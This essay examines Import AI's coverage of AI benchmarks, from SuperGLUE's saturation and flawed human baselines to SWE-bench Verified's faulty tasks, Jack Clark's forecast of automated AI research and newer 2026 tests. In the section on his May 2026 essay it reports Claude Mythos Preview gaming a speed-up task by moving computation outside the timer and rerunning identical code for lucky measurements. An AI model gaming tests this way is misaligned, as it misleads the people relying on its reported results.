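# Import AI on benchmarks, evaluation and benchmark saturation

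## Import AI and the saturation of SuperGLUE

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written since 2016. It covers research papers, policy and the industry. Year after year, Clark has written about how researchers measure what AI systems can do and how soon those measures become too easy for the systems.

Clark came to AI from journalism. He lists his earlier jobs on the newsletter's subscription page: reporter at The Register, a British technology site, reporter at Bloomberg, and then policy director of OpenAI. He had left Bloomberg by 2 August 2016, according to 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile of him. In the fourth issue of Import AI, he told readers that he was joining OpenAI and would keep writing in his spare time. He announced his departure from OpenAI in January 2021, when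 he was also co-chair of the AI Index, a Stanford report that tracks progress in AI. *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) gives his present title as head of public benefit at Anthropic.

The format of the newsletter's items has changed little since 2019. Items open with a headline and a joking line between ellipses, followed by a summary of a paper with its main scores and a paragraph headed "Why this matters". Clark gives his own interpretation in that last paragraph, so readers can usually check it against the findings in the summary.

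There is good reason to check, because Clark helps run Anthropic, whose models compete on the tests he writes about. Forbes put his fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026, 凤凰网 reports. When Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, used benchmark results to argue that AI research will soon run without people, several of the top scores came from Anthropic's models. In October 2026 Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, called himself a narrator of events in AI, an agent behind them and a translator between communities, and said he was trying "to be clear about my own culpability". That statement addresses his responsibility, but not the narrower worry that someone with a stake in fast progress may read an ambiguous score as fast progress. This worry applies less to SuperGLUE, where the winners were Google and Microsoft.

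### Terms, and why a perfect model scores 94%

An evaluation, or eval, is any systematic test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Many benchmarks come with a human baseline, the score that people get on the same tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that the scores no longer distinguish between them.

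A score can mislead long before that. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, inflates it. A test may also lack construct validity, the degree to which it measures the intended ability. For example, a reading test has very little construct validity if a system can pass it by looking for the word "not".

The ceiling is usually below 100%, because the people who label test questions make mistakes. Clark gives the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for testing image recognition, where about 6% of the labels in the validation set are wrong or ambiguous. A model that named every picture correctly would score about 94%, because its answers would be marked against those labels.

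The figure matches the count by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Their software compared a model's predictions with the labels and flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images. Five paid workers then looked at each flagged image, and the researchers counted an error wherever fewer than three agreed with the label. They found 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation images.

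So 94% is a rough figure. In 1,721 of those images, most workers rejected the recorded label, so a correct answer would be marked wrong. In the other 1,195, either the picture showed both of the objects the workers were choosing between or the workers reached no majority, so a sensible answer might match the label by luck. By this count, a faultless model would score between 94.2% and 96.6%, and any label errors the software missed would lower that range.

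A model can also score above the ceiling by learning the mistakes that labellers tend to make. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and did worse on the same images once people had corrected the labels. The last few points near the top of a benchmark may therefore come from reproducing labelling mistakes. However, correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet itself.

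### From GLUE to SuperGLUE

GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks, appeared in 2018 and was a useful test for little more than a year. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE* that OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. By early July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the researchers' estimate of 87.1 for people without special expertise.

Clark (2019) covered the replacement that April in *Import AI 143*. In the "Why this matters" paragraph, Clark called well-designed benchmarks among the best tools for judging progress, and reasoned that when progress makes them obsolete quickly, "the field is developing quickly". In a joking line above the item, Clark told GLUE that it had been too easy. These are two different explanations for why a benchmark becomes obsolete quickly. Systems may have improved fast or the test may have been weak,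 and the speed alone is not enough to tell which.

The rise in GLUE scores from 72.8 to 88.4 was a real improvement on a fixed set of tasks, and it took models past the human score. But the models still struggled with some kinds of inference. On GLUE's diagnostic set of inference problems, which experts wrote, models scored 0.42 and people scored 0.80, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect.

Wang and colleagues put out a public call for SuperGLUE tasks and received about 30 proposals. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and current systems could not. They settled on eight, including the two hardest from GLUE, and gave each equal weight in the average score. At launch, their best baseline, a version of BERT with extra training, scored 71.5 against a human estimate of 89.8. They expected the gap to be hard to close.

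The gap between models and the human baseline on SuperGLUE closed in under two years. In January 2021, Clark reported in *Import AI 230* that the benchmark "has been solved". Google had scored 90, after Microsoft briefly led with 89.9, and the human baseline was 89.8. Clark thought this was good because SuperGLUE is a suite of distinct tests, so a high score indicates "a decent amount of generality", but bad because SuperGLUE had itself replaced a saturated test. With this one saturated too, he asked, "how do we know what additional progress means?"

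The positive half of that verdict is the weaker one, because a top average could belong to a method that adapts well to eight tasks one at a time and produces eight specialised models. Wang and colleagues let teams train on examples from each task and did not require a submission to share any parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) across tasks. Their own baseline used a separate copy of BERT for nearly every task. Later results are consistent with this. On COPA, where a system picks the likelier of two causes or effects, specialised systems scored around 99. ChatGPT, which can attempt far more kinds of work, scored 58.0 without task-specific training, not far above the 50 expected from random guessing.

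### What the systems beat

The ChatGPT figure appears in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023), a critique of claims that machines had overtaken people in natural language understanding (NLU). Much of the paper concerns where the human numbers came from. The table breaks down the 89.8 by task, averaging the metrics where a task has two, as the benchmark's scoring does.

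| Task | What it asks | Human score | Test items people answered | How the human score came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no question about a passage | 89.0 | 100 of 3,245 | Majority of five workers, $23.75 an hour |
| CB | Does the text commit its author to a claim? | 97.4 | 100 of 250 | As BoolQ |
| COPA | Likelier cause or effect | 100.0 | 100 of 500 | As BoolQ |
| MultiRC | Which answers about a paragraph are true? | 66.9 | 166 of 166 | Majority of four annotators, pay unknown |
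| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in news text | 91.5 | 10,000 of 10,000 | Online workers, $3.60 an hour |
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 93.6 | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of five workers, $17 an hour |
| WiC | Same sense of a word in two contexts? | 80.0 | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individual scores |
| WSC | Whom or what does a pronoun refer to? | 100.0 | 100 or 146 of 146 | As BoolQ |

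The records are inconsistent. Tedeschi and colleagues give two different sample sizes for WSC, and Wang and colleagues list 300 test items for RTE, which cannot be right if people answered 500 of them.

The eight tasks count equally, so a 0.2-point lead in the average equals 1.6 points on a single task. On BoolQ, people got 89 of 100 sampled questions right. Two more correct answers would have raised the human average to just over 90, putting people back ahead of Google. Getting three more of the 146 pronouns in WSC right would raise a model's average by more than the whole lead.

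The usual formula for sampling error leads to the same conclusion. If people answer a share *p* of *n* sampled questions correctly, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which is 3.1 points for BoolQ, 2.3 for WiC and 1.1 for RTE. Combining these errors and dividing by eight, the number of tasks in the average, gives the human average a standard error of about 0.5 points from these three tasks alone. That is two and a half times the 0.2-point lead, so the lead cannot establish that Google's system did better than these particular workers, let alone people in general.

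This objection also soon stopped applying. By 2023 the human baseline had dropped to eighth on the leaderboard, and the best score on one of MultiRC's two metrics was 7.8 points above the human score. Sampling error does not explain a gap that large. Bad labels and careless or underpaid work might explain much of it, and Tedeschi and colleagues emphasize these faults most.

Some SuperGLUE examples have answers that are hard to defend. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the recorded answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is yes. In one MultiRC item, "Mass of the object" is marked true and "The object's mass" is marked false. A careful reader loses marks on such items, while a system trained on thousands of similar ones may learn which answers the labellers tended to give.

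Tedeschi and colleagues describe an experiment at a conference in Copenhagen in which 25 participants judged six WiC items. On three of them, more people voted against the official label than for it. Six items are far too few to estimate an error rate, but disputed labels may explain why the five best systems of 2023 all scored between 77.1 and 77.7 on WiC, below the human score of 80, and those scores may be close to the highest achievable.

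An earlier study of GLUE, which Tedeschi and colleagues cite, suggests how much noise of this kind could lower human scores relative to those of models. When the study kept only the questions on which all five annotators agreed, the comparison moved in people's favour by more than 3 points on average. GLUE is a different benchmark, so the figure does not carry over to SuperGLUE, but it is fifteen times the January 2021 margin.

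Construct validity is a separate problem. Researchers found that in CB, a claim is usually labeled true when its wording appears unchanged in the text, and false when the text negates it with a phrase like "I don't think". A system can learn that pattern without following the conversation. Earlier work on other language-inference tests had shown that BERT relied on such cues, and its accuracy fell to chance or below on questions written so that the cues pointed to the wrong answer. Contamination was also a known problem by January 2021, when VentureBeat's report on the SuperGLUE result cited a study of other benchmarks in which 60% to 70% of the models' answers appeared somewhere in the training sets.

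None of this proves that people were ahead, and Tedeschi and colleagues acknowledge that without fair experiments, nobody can claim that humans are still better either. Microsoft's own researchers made a more careful claim than "solved", writing that their model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding.

Clark's claim about saturation is better supported than his claim about models passing the human baseline, and it doesn't depend on that baseline, though his item conflates the two. Sam Bowman, a co-author of SuperGLUE, told VentureBeat that he saw no reason to expect the benchmark to detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin. Later leaderboard scores support this. On COPA, the five best systems of 2023 scored between 97.4 and 99.4.

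### The tests Clark asked for

In issue 230, Clark proposed addressing saturation with more and harder tests, assembled into suites. He named Dynabench as a candidate, a platform whose tasks in language inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech were still far from solved. Dynabench also addresses the complaint that fixed tests become too easy. People look at a model's output and write new examples aimed at its weaknesses, so the test changes as models improve.

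Continually updating a benchmark has drawbacks. Tedeschi and colleagues point out that the new questions depend on which model the writers were trying to fool, and that large numbers of them can fill a test with rare cases. Writers may also keep targeting the same few weaknesses. A larger suite alone would not have fixed the problems with the human score of 89.8, which came from small samples and faulty labels. When the critique appeared in 2023, most Dynabench tasks reported no human score at all, so anyone who wanted to call one of them solved would first have had to test people on it.

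## The May 2026 essay: solved tests as evidence of automated AI research

In January 2021, Clark asked what further progress would mean once a benchmark was solved. By May 2026, he was using solved benchmarks as evidence that AI research and development might soon happen without human involvement. In *Automating AI Research*, the essay that fills issue 455, he put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. The same week, he told Axios reporters in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the trend would, if anything, speed up.

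Clark means that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, trains its own successor without human help. He thought a weaker model could demonstrate this within a year or two. He said that if no frontier model has done it by the end of 2028, he will have been wrong, and he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency that people will have to invent a way past.

Clark starts from the fact that much of the day-to-day work of AI research is engineering, such as cleaning data, launching experiments and fixing what breaks when a system gets bigger. Scores on tests of such work have risen steeply, so he concludes that AI can already automate a great deal of AI engineering, perhaps all of it. Research without people also needs new ideas, and he extrapolates that models may become creative enough to supply them if scaling trends continue. The 60% is his judgment after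 looking at all the scores together, not a figure calculated from them.

| Test | Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix reported problems in real software | About 2% (Claude 2, late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| Time horizon | Tasks of varying length, mostly in software | 30 seconds (GPT-3.5, 2022) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) |
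| CORE-Bench, hardest level | Rerun a published study's code and answer questions about the output | 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 past data-science contests | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Train small models further to raise their scores | None given | 25–28% (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, April 2026); people: 51% |
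| Training speed-up | Make a small model's training code run faster | 2.9× (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 52× (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines an AI system's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Clark's figures rise 1,440-fold overall, with intermediate values of 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and about 6 hours in 2025.

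PostTrainBench is the one test in the table where people are still well ahead, and Clark slightly overstates how close the AI systems have come. He writes that they achieve about half the uplift that human researchers do, but the figures, 25–28% for the AI systems and 51% for people, are final scores. Uplift is only what the training adds, so unless the small models started from zero, the AI systems' share of the human uplift is smaller than the ratio of the scores.

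Two of the later results, the 93.9% and the 52×, come from Anthropic's own runs. For comparison, a person is expected to need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speed-up on the training task. In the system card (the document of test results that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes cheated on this task by moving the computation into a function outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured almost nothing. Anthropic threw those runs out and had people check the best scores.

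### The aggregate trend

Clark anticipates the complaint that these tests are flawed. He writes that all benchmarks are flawed and that readers should assume he knows the drawbacks of each. He relies on "the aggregate trend" across all of them.

Whether that works depends on the kind of flaw. Suppose each score has two errors, one peculiar to that test and one common to all the tests. The average of *n* tests then has an error with variance σ²(common) + σ²(peculiar)/*n*, so adding tests reduces only the peculiar part. If the two errors are equally large, going from one test to six reduces the typical error by about 24%, and going from one to a million reduces it by only 29%.

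Clark has a partial defense because he argues from a trend. An error that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't change the difference between an early score and a late one. Errors that grow over time can still mislead him, and contamination is probably one of them. The answers to a public benchmark stay on the internet, people discuss them, and each new generation of models trains on a later copy of the web.

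Anthropic has built a formal version of Clark's mosaic. Its researchers used a statistical method from educational testing to place the difficulty of hundreds of benchmarks and the ability of about 300 models on one scale. They found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, depending on where they split the trend line. They said their greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. They also had few benchmarks hard enough to measure its ability precisely. Clark's evidence, a half-dozen tests he picked by hand, is almost certainly at least as sensitive to selection.

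### What 93.9% on SWE-bench means

Clark calls SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding competency and for AI's effect on software engineering. Each task is based on a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that a person later fixed. The AI system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that it passes tests the system never sees. Some tests check that the problem is fixed, and others check that the change hasn't broken other features.

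The two ends of Clark's series come from different sets of tasks. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected 2,294 tasks from 12 projects for *SWE-bench* (2023), and Claude 2 solved 1.96% of them. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 of those tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three of them judged each task, and one serious objection was enough to exclude it. More than two-thirds of the tasks failed.

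The cleaned set gives higher scores. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model search and edit files. On another subset, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. So part of the rise from 2% comes from the cleaned tasks and better scaffolds rather than better models.

Still, the change of task set accounts for little of the rise. Claude 2 solved about 45 tasks. Even if all of them had survived the screening, it would have scored 9% on Verified, and the rise to 93.9% would still be about 85 points.

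The 93.9% itself is harder to interpret. In February 2026, three months before Clark's essay, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to make. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 are 16.4% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

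In 49 of the 82 tasks, a correct solution could fail for not matching some detail of the original fix. One set of tests checks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. Another 26 tasks have tests for features that the description leaves out. The remaining seven have various other problems.

If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 tasks in an average run, so it must have passed more than 50 of the 82. The auditors described the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some of those passes may be guesses. A model familiar with a project's conventions might guess the expected name. Other passes may come from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them used release notes from a later version of the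 software. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce parts of the original fixes word for word.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, earlier gave a lower estimate of the share of flawed tasks, 5% to 10%, which would make 93.9% about what a faultless system should score. It reasoned that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, had accepted every original fix, and that annotators had screened every task. But a maintainer's approval shows only that one fix was good, not that the tests would accept a different good fix. Tests that reject good fixes were the fault OpenAI's auditors found most often. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

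Anthropic checked for memorized answers by having a Claude-based checker compare each solution with the human fix. It then removed the suspicious tasks. At the checker's main setting, this cut Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points, and Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement. However, both models may have seen the same fixes, so the comparison is better evidence for the lead than for the 93.9% score.

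SWE-bench Pro, a harder set on which OpenAI found less contamination, provides better evidence of the improvement. The newer model scored 77.8% on it and the older one 53.4%, a wider gap than on Verified. Clark therefore has good evidence for saying that AI systems have become much better at coding. But the 93.9% score on Verified doesn't mean that a model can handle 94% of the problems a software team meets, partly because most Verified tasks are small. Annotators estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

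Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one maintainers apply. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they would real submissions, without telling them who or what had written each one. It also included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those fixes, a sign of how much such decisions vary, so METR divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68.

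After that adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge into the project. The acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some rejected changes were merely untidy, but some broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

METR leaves open whether the models could meet the maintainers' standard, since they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't justify simply halving Mythos Preview's score. For Clark's trend, it matters more whether the gap grows. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error, when the comparison includes only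 the leading model of each period.

### Tasks that a program can grade

New, private tests can avoid contamination. A bias towards tasks with checkable answers is harder to avoid, because automatic grading makes a benchmark cheap to run and easy to repeat. Clark notes this bias once, when he warns that writing kernels, the code that maps a model's operations onto chips, suits AI unusually well because the rewards are easy to verify. The same warning applies to most of his other evidence, because a program grades SWE-bench, CORE-Bench, MLE-bench and PostTrainBench, and a timer grades the speed-up task.

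Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree with him here in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and accept that progress on verifiable tasks has been rapid. But they see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones, where nobody can specify in advance what success looks like. Kapoor and Narayanan have experience with verifiable tasks, having helped create CORE-Bench.

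Their evidence comes from an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors reviewed the two papers the agents wrote and rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

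The agents had proposed sensible directions, similar to those of the human authors, but abandoned them after trying them on tiny or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

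Two papers is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they are known for a position in this debate, and say they recruited collaborators who did not all share it. A single experiment also can't show that a chasm is growing, because that would take repeated measurements with newer models. The result does fit other findings. In November 2026, METR also found models weaker on tasks that need judgment, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports.

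The two sides disagree most about what follows if the weakness persists. Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1−*p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. A hundredfold speedup would therefore nearly double the total pace of AI research if it applied to half the work, and raise it about ninefold if it applied to 90%, with people still doing the remaining tenth. They add that they do not yet know whether self-improving AI would need to do open-ended research.

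### Routine work and daily use

Clark's best reply is that AI research may hardly need radical new ideas. He thinks it is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Ideas like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. In May, Clark thought AI could not yet produce such ideas but could still advance itself without them, though more slowly.

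This is a good answer to anyone who demands that AI produce ideas as original as Einstein's. It works less well against the experiment that Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluations. The agents there failed to notice that a dataset was too small, to leave a dead end and to use the time they had left, none of which required a revolutionary idea. Someone scaling up a model needs that sort of judgment every week, and it is part of the unglamorous work that Clark believes AI can take over.

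He also cites engineers' daily work, writing that most people he meets at the leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems. A month later, he and his colleague Marina Favaro reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. This kind of evidence is valuable because it avoids the main faults of SWE-bench. AI systems can't have memorized the answers to new problems, and merged code has passed the company's own checks.

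But a share of code measures volume, and is weak evidence of who decided what to write. Heavy use also doesn't always mean faster work. METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers were slower when they used AI. The models are far better now, but the result is a reason to measure speed as well as use.

Some figures from inside companies also show AI completing much shorter tasks than the time horizon suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that AI completes in real use at OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's measure. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's. He based the extrapolations on a general index of ability rather than METR's own measurements, and he had little data from Anthropic.

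A month before Clark's essay, Anthropic itself reported the evidence most awkward for his argument. Mythos Preview had beaten the best human results on every task in the company's older suite of automated research tests, so the suite could no longer show that the model fell short. Anthropic still judged, mainly from daily use, that the model did not "seem close" to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In one example, the model finished an optimization job and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

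In a survey of 18 staff members, one thought the model could already replace a junior researcher or engineer. In another survey, the typical reported gain in individual productivity was about fourfold, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress, since testing new ideas still takes computing power. So in April 2026, results from daily use matched the scores on engineering but not on research.

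That assessment described one model, and Clark was forecasting two and a half years ahead. By November 2026, METR had studied Anthropic's internal data and reported that AI might be doubling the company's pace of progress, according to Newsroom America's account of the heavily redacted report. This supports Clark's forecast better than another saturated benchmark would, because it concerns the speed of research. But it is evidence that researchers work faster with AI, and the 60% is Clark's probability that a model will train its successor without them.

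## Harder tests in 2026 and how long they last

Few outsiders can see internal data like Anthropic's, so most people still rely on public tests to judge what AI systems can do. During 2026, Clark covered several tests that give an AI system a long task, the tools to do it and some freedom in how to approach it.

### Programs, budgets and a faulty simulator

In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an AI system has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The system gets the program's documentation and a working copy that it can run as often as it likes, and its version must reproduce the original's behavior down to the exact text of the output. A question-and-answer test could measure a model's knowledge of how such a program works, but not its ability to plan a replacement for 16,000 lines of code and still make sensible changes hours later. Clark mentioned the benchmark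 in issue 453, when its builders announced it in April 2026, and returned to it in July after the full release.

Clark reports in *Import AI 466* that AI systems had at least one perfect run on 17 of the benchmark's 25 programs and scored over 99% on four more. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI and METR think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The two groups estimate that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Clark called the benchmark hard but "perhaps a little too easy".

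The count of 17 is generous, since a program that a system rebuilds once in many attempts counts the same as one it rebuilds every time. The estimates of human time are also rough. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who developed MirrorCode, said that his estimate of several weeks for one 16,000-line program was "extremely speculative".

Clark thinks the result shows that AI systems can "self-orient", which he considers more important than better coding. He means that they can learn how an unfamiliar thing works by interacting with it, and then build their own version. He suggests that AI agents might one day bootstrap their own industrial civilization this way, with only black-box access to ours. The result is weak evidence for that, because very little of an industrial economy can be studied the way a MirrorCode program can. The program responds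 to every query instantly, exactly and at almost no cost, and the AI system also has the program's documentation, which Clark's summary leaves out. Adamczewski said the tasks are also specified so precisely that the system can tell how much progress it has made.

FrontierML tests whether an AI system can spend money well. For each of 21 machine-learning tasks, the system gets a description, a few sample cases, 12 hours on an ordinary computer and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 for computing power and data. It must deliver a trained model, which the researchers run on a large set of unseen cases. Unlike an exam, FrontierML requires the system to decide what to buy, what to train and when to stop.

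In *Import AI 481*, Clark gives the results as gains in the average score. With $10, the human baseline gained 56 points and the best AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, gained 45.4. With $200, they gained 66.1 and 58.8. The gap shrank from 10.6 points to 7.3, though the human may have had less room left to improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, gained only 4.1 more points with $200 than with $10.

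Clark reads this as AI systems learning to subcontract to improve themselves, and he expects a machine economy in which they hire one another. But the systems use the wallet to buy computing power and data, not the services of a specialist. They also train separate models for jobs such as generating screenshots, rather than improving themselves. FrontierML is better evidence for the narrower claim in his May essay, that AI can do much of the engineering in AI research. In 28% of runs, the system added newly trained parts to an existing model or trained a model from scratch.

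SciResearch-Eval, which Clark covered a week later in issue 482, tests whether an AI system can judge how wrong it might be. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built it around the standard problem of working out a material's thermal properties by heating a sample. The system gets one experiment, designs four more and uses a simulator to fit the measurements. Sometimes the simulator is too coarse or leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample, and the researchers don't tell the system. For each property, the system reports a range that should have a 95% chance of containing the true value.

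The researchers use a proper scoring rule, under which a model gets the best average score by reporting its actual uncertainty. A common rule for predicted ranges adds the width of the range to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, so lower scores are better. A range 10 units wide that contains the true value scores 10, while a range 2 units wide that misses by one unit scores 42. A multiple-choice test gives the same mark for the same answer, regardless of how certain the model is.

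Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 reliably noticed at their default settings when the simulator lacked real physics. The Claude 5.5 models did so only at their highest reasoning setting, and older and open-weight models didn't do so at all. Clark concludes that powerful models are careful as real scientists are. The models that noticed the missing physics caught a problem that matters in research, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations kept drawing conclusions from tiny datasets. But this is one laboratory problem with a known answer, and the two experiments used different models. A model that checks its simulator may still be poor at choosing what to study.

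### Are tests dying faster?

MirrorCode might suggest that even very hard tests now last only months. Clark's own examples don't show a steady decline.

| Benchmark | Launch | Early score | Later score | Months | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 72.8 | 88.4 (July 2019) | 15 | 1.0 |
| SuperGLUE | April 2019 | 71.5 | 90 (January 2021) | 21 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2.0 | 93.9 (April 2026) | 30 | 3.1 |
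| CORE-Bench, hardest level | September 2024 | 21.5 | 95.5 (December 2025) | 15 | 4.9 |

The later scores for GLUE and SuperGLUE mark when systems passed the human baseline, and those for the other two are close to the ceiling. The SWE-bench row switches to the easier Verified tasks, which OpenAI released in August 2024, and counting from then gives 20 months instead of 30. CORE-Bench lasted about as long as GLUE had six years earlier.

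AI systems started with much lower scores on the newer tests, so they gained more points per month. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so these faster gains don't show that progress accelerated. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that scores can usually rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. Going from 20% to 40% on CORE-Bench may have been easier than gaining the last few points on GLUE.

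Lists of saturated tests are also biased towards showing that newer tests saturate faster. A test launched in January 2026 can be on such a list today only if it lasted less than a year, while a test from 2018 could have lasted up to eight. Clark's four examples show no decline in how long tests last despite that bias, but four tests are too few to rule one out.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, thinks tests become saturated in batches, when AI systems gain a new kind of ability. This explains how long tests last better than a steady decline does. GPT-4 saturated many language tests, reasoning models did the same to a set of maths tests, and coding agents have now done it to software tasks. How long a test lasts therefore depends partly on when it is released. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in late 2023 and by his estimate lasted two years,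 through the arrival of reasoning models. Adamczewski had expected MirrorCode to be very hard, but AI systems could already do many of the early tasks before its release.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample of 60 text-based benchmarks. They recorded 14 properties of each, including its age, its size and whether outsiders could see the test data. They then tested whether each benchmark could still separate the five best models. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get *R*, then calculated a saturation index, exp(−*R*²), which runs from 0 to 1. The index was at least 0.7, which they call high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

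That "nearly half" depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues counted questions. They used the square root of the number of questions in each benchmark, because a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise have dominated the results. Suppose a test has 2,500 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 87%. Under this method, it is treated as a 50-question test, its index is 0.80, and it counts as saturated. With all 2,500 questions, the gap is 3.3 standard errors and the index is almost zero. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

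The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Five models that all do equally badly will produce a high value, even though they have plenty of room to improve on the test. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. Their 29 benchmarks may therefore include some that a better model could make useful again.

Many benchmarks are saturated within two years. By the study's measure, 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the study records only which benchmarks are saturated now, not when that happened, so we can't tell from it whether they used to last longer.

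The paper's advice for test builders is also less certain than its abstract suggests. Tests that experts put together held up better than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced tests were older on average. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Hiding the test data appeared to make no difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden data. If two of those four were saturated, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 93%.

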